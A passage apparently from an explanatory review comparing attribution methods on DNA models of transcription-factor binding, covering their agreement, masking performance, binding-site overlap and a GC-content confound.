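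They trained three kinds of DNA model to predict the binding of five transcription factors. ISM and LIME had the highest average rank correlation between their scores, at 0.373. Among each method's 20 highest-scoring positions, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients overlapped most, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.494 (the number of positions in both lists divided by the number in either). On both measures, the most similar pair came from the same family, unlike in the brain-recording study described earlier.

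DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients shared about two thirds of their top positions, more than any other pair of methods. Their Jaccard similarity was 0.494, and two lists of 20 with 13 positions in common have a similarity of 13/27 = 0.48. Zhou and colleagues therefore understate the overlap when they take 0.494 to mean that methods agree on fewer than half of the most important positions.

The methods also differed in how well they predicted the effect of masking letters. For the transcription factor CTCF on one of the models, masking the letters that ISM ranked highest reduced the predicted probability fastest, followed by LIME and Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian did worst. But Integrated Gradients did best on this model for most of the transcription factors, so neither family was consistently ahead.

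Zhou and colleagues then checked whether each method's highest-scoring stretch of DNA overlapped with a known binding site. The median overlap was above 0.5 for every method on CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, but close to zero for SP1 and TBP. Both factors bind in regions unusually rich in G and C or in A and T, so a model can predict binding from the overall mix of letters without finding the site.

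If the models relied on the proportion of G and C, the attributions could be right about the models and still miss the binding site. SQUID would have the same problem, because an accurate additive surrogate for such a model would give positive coefficients to G and C throughout the sequence, and the binding site would not stand out.
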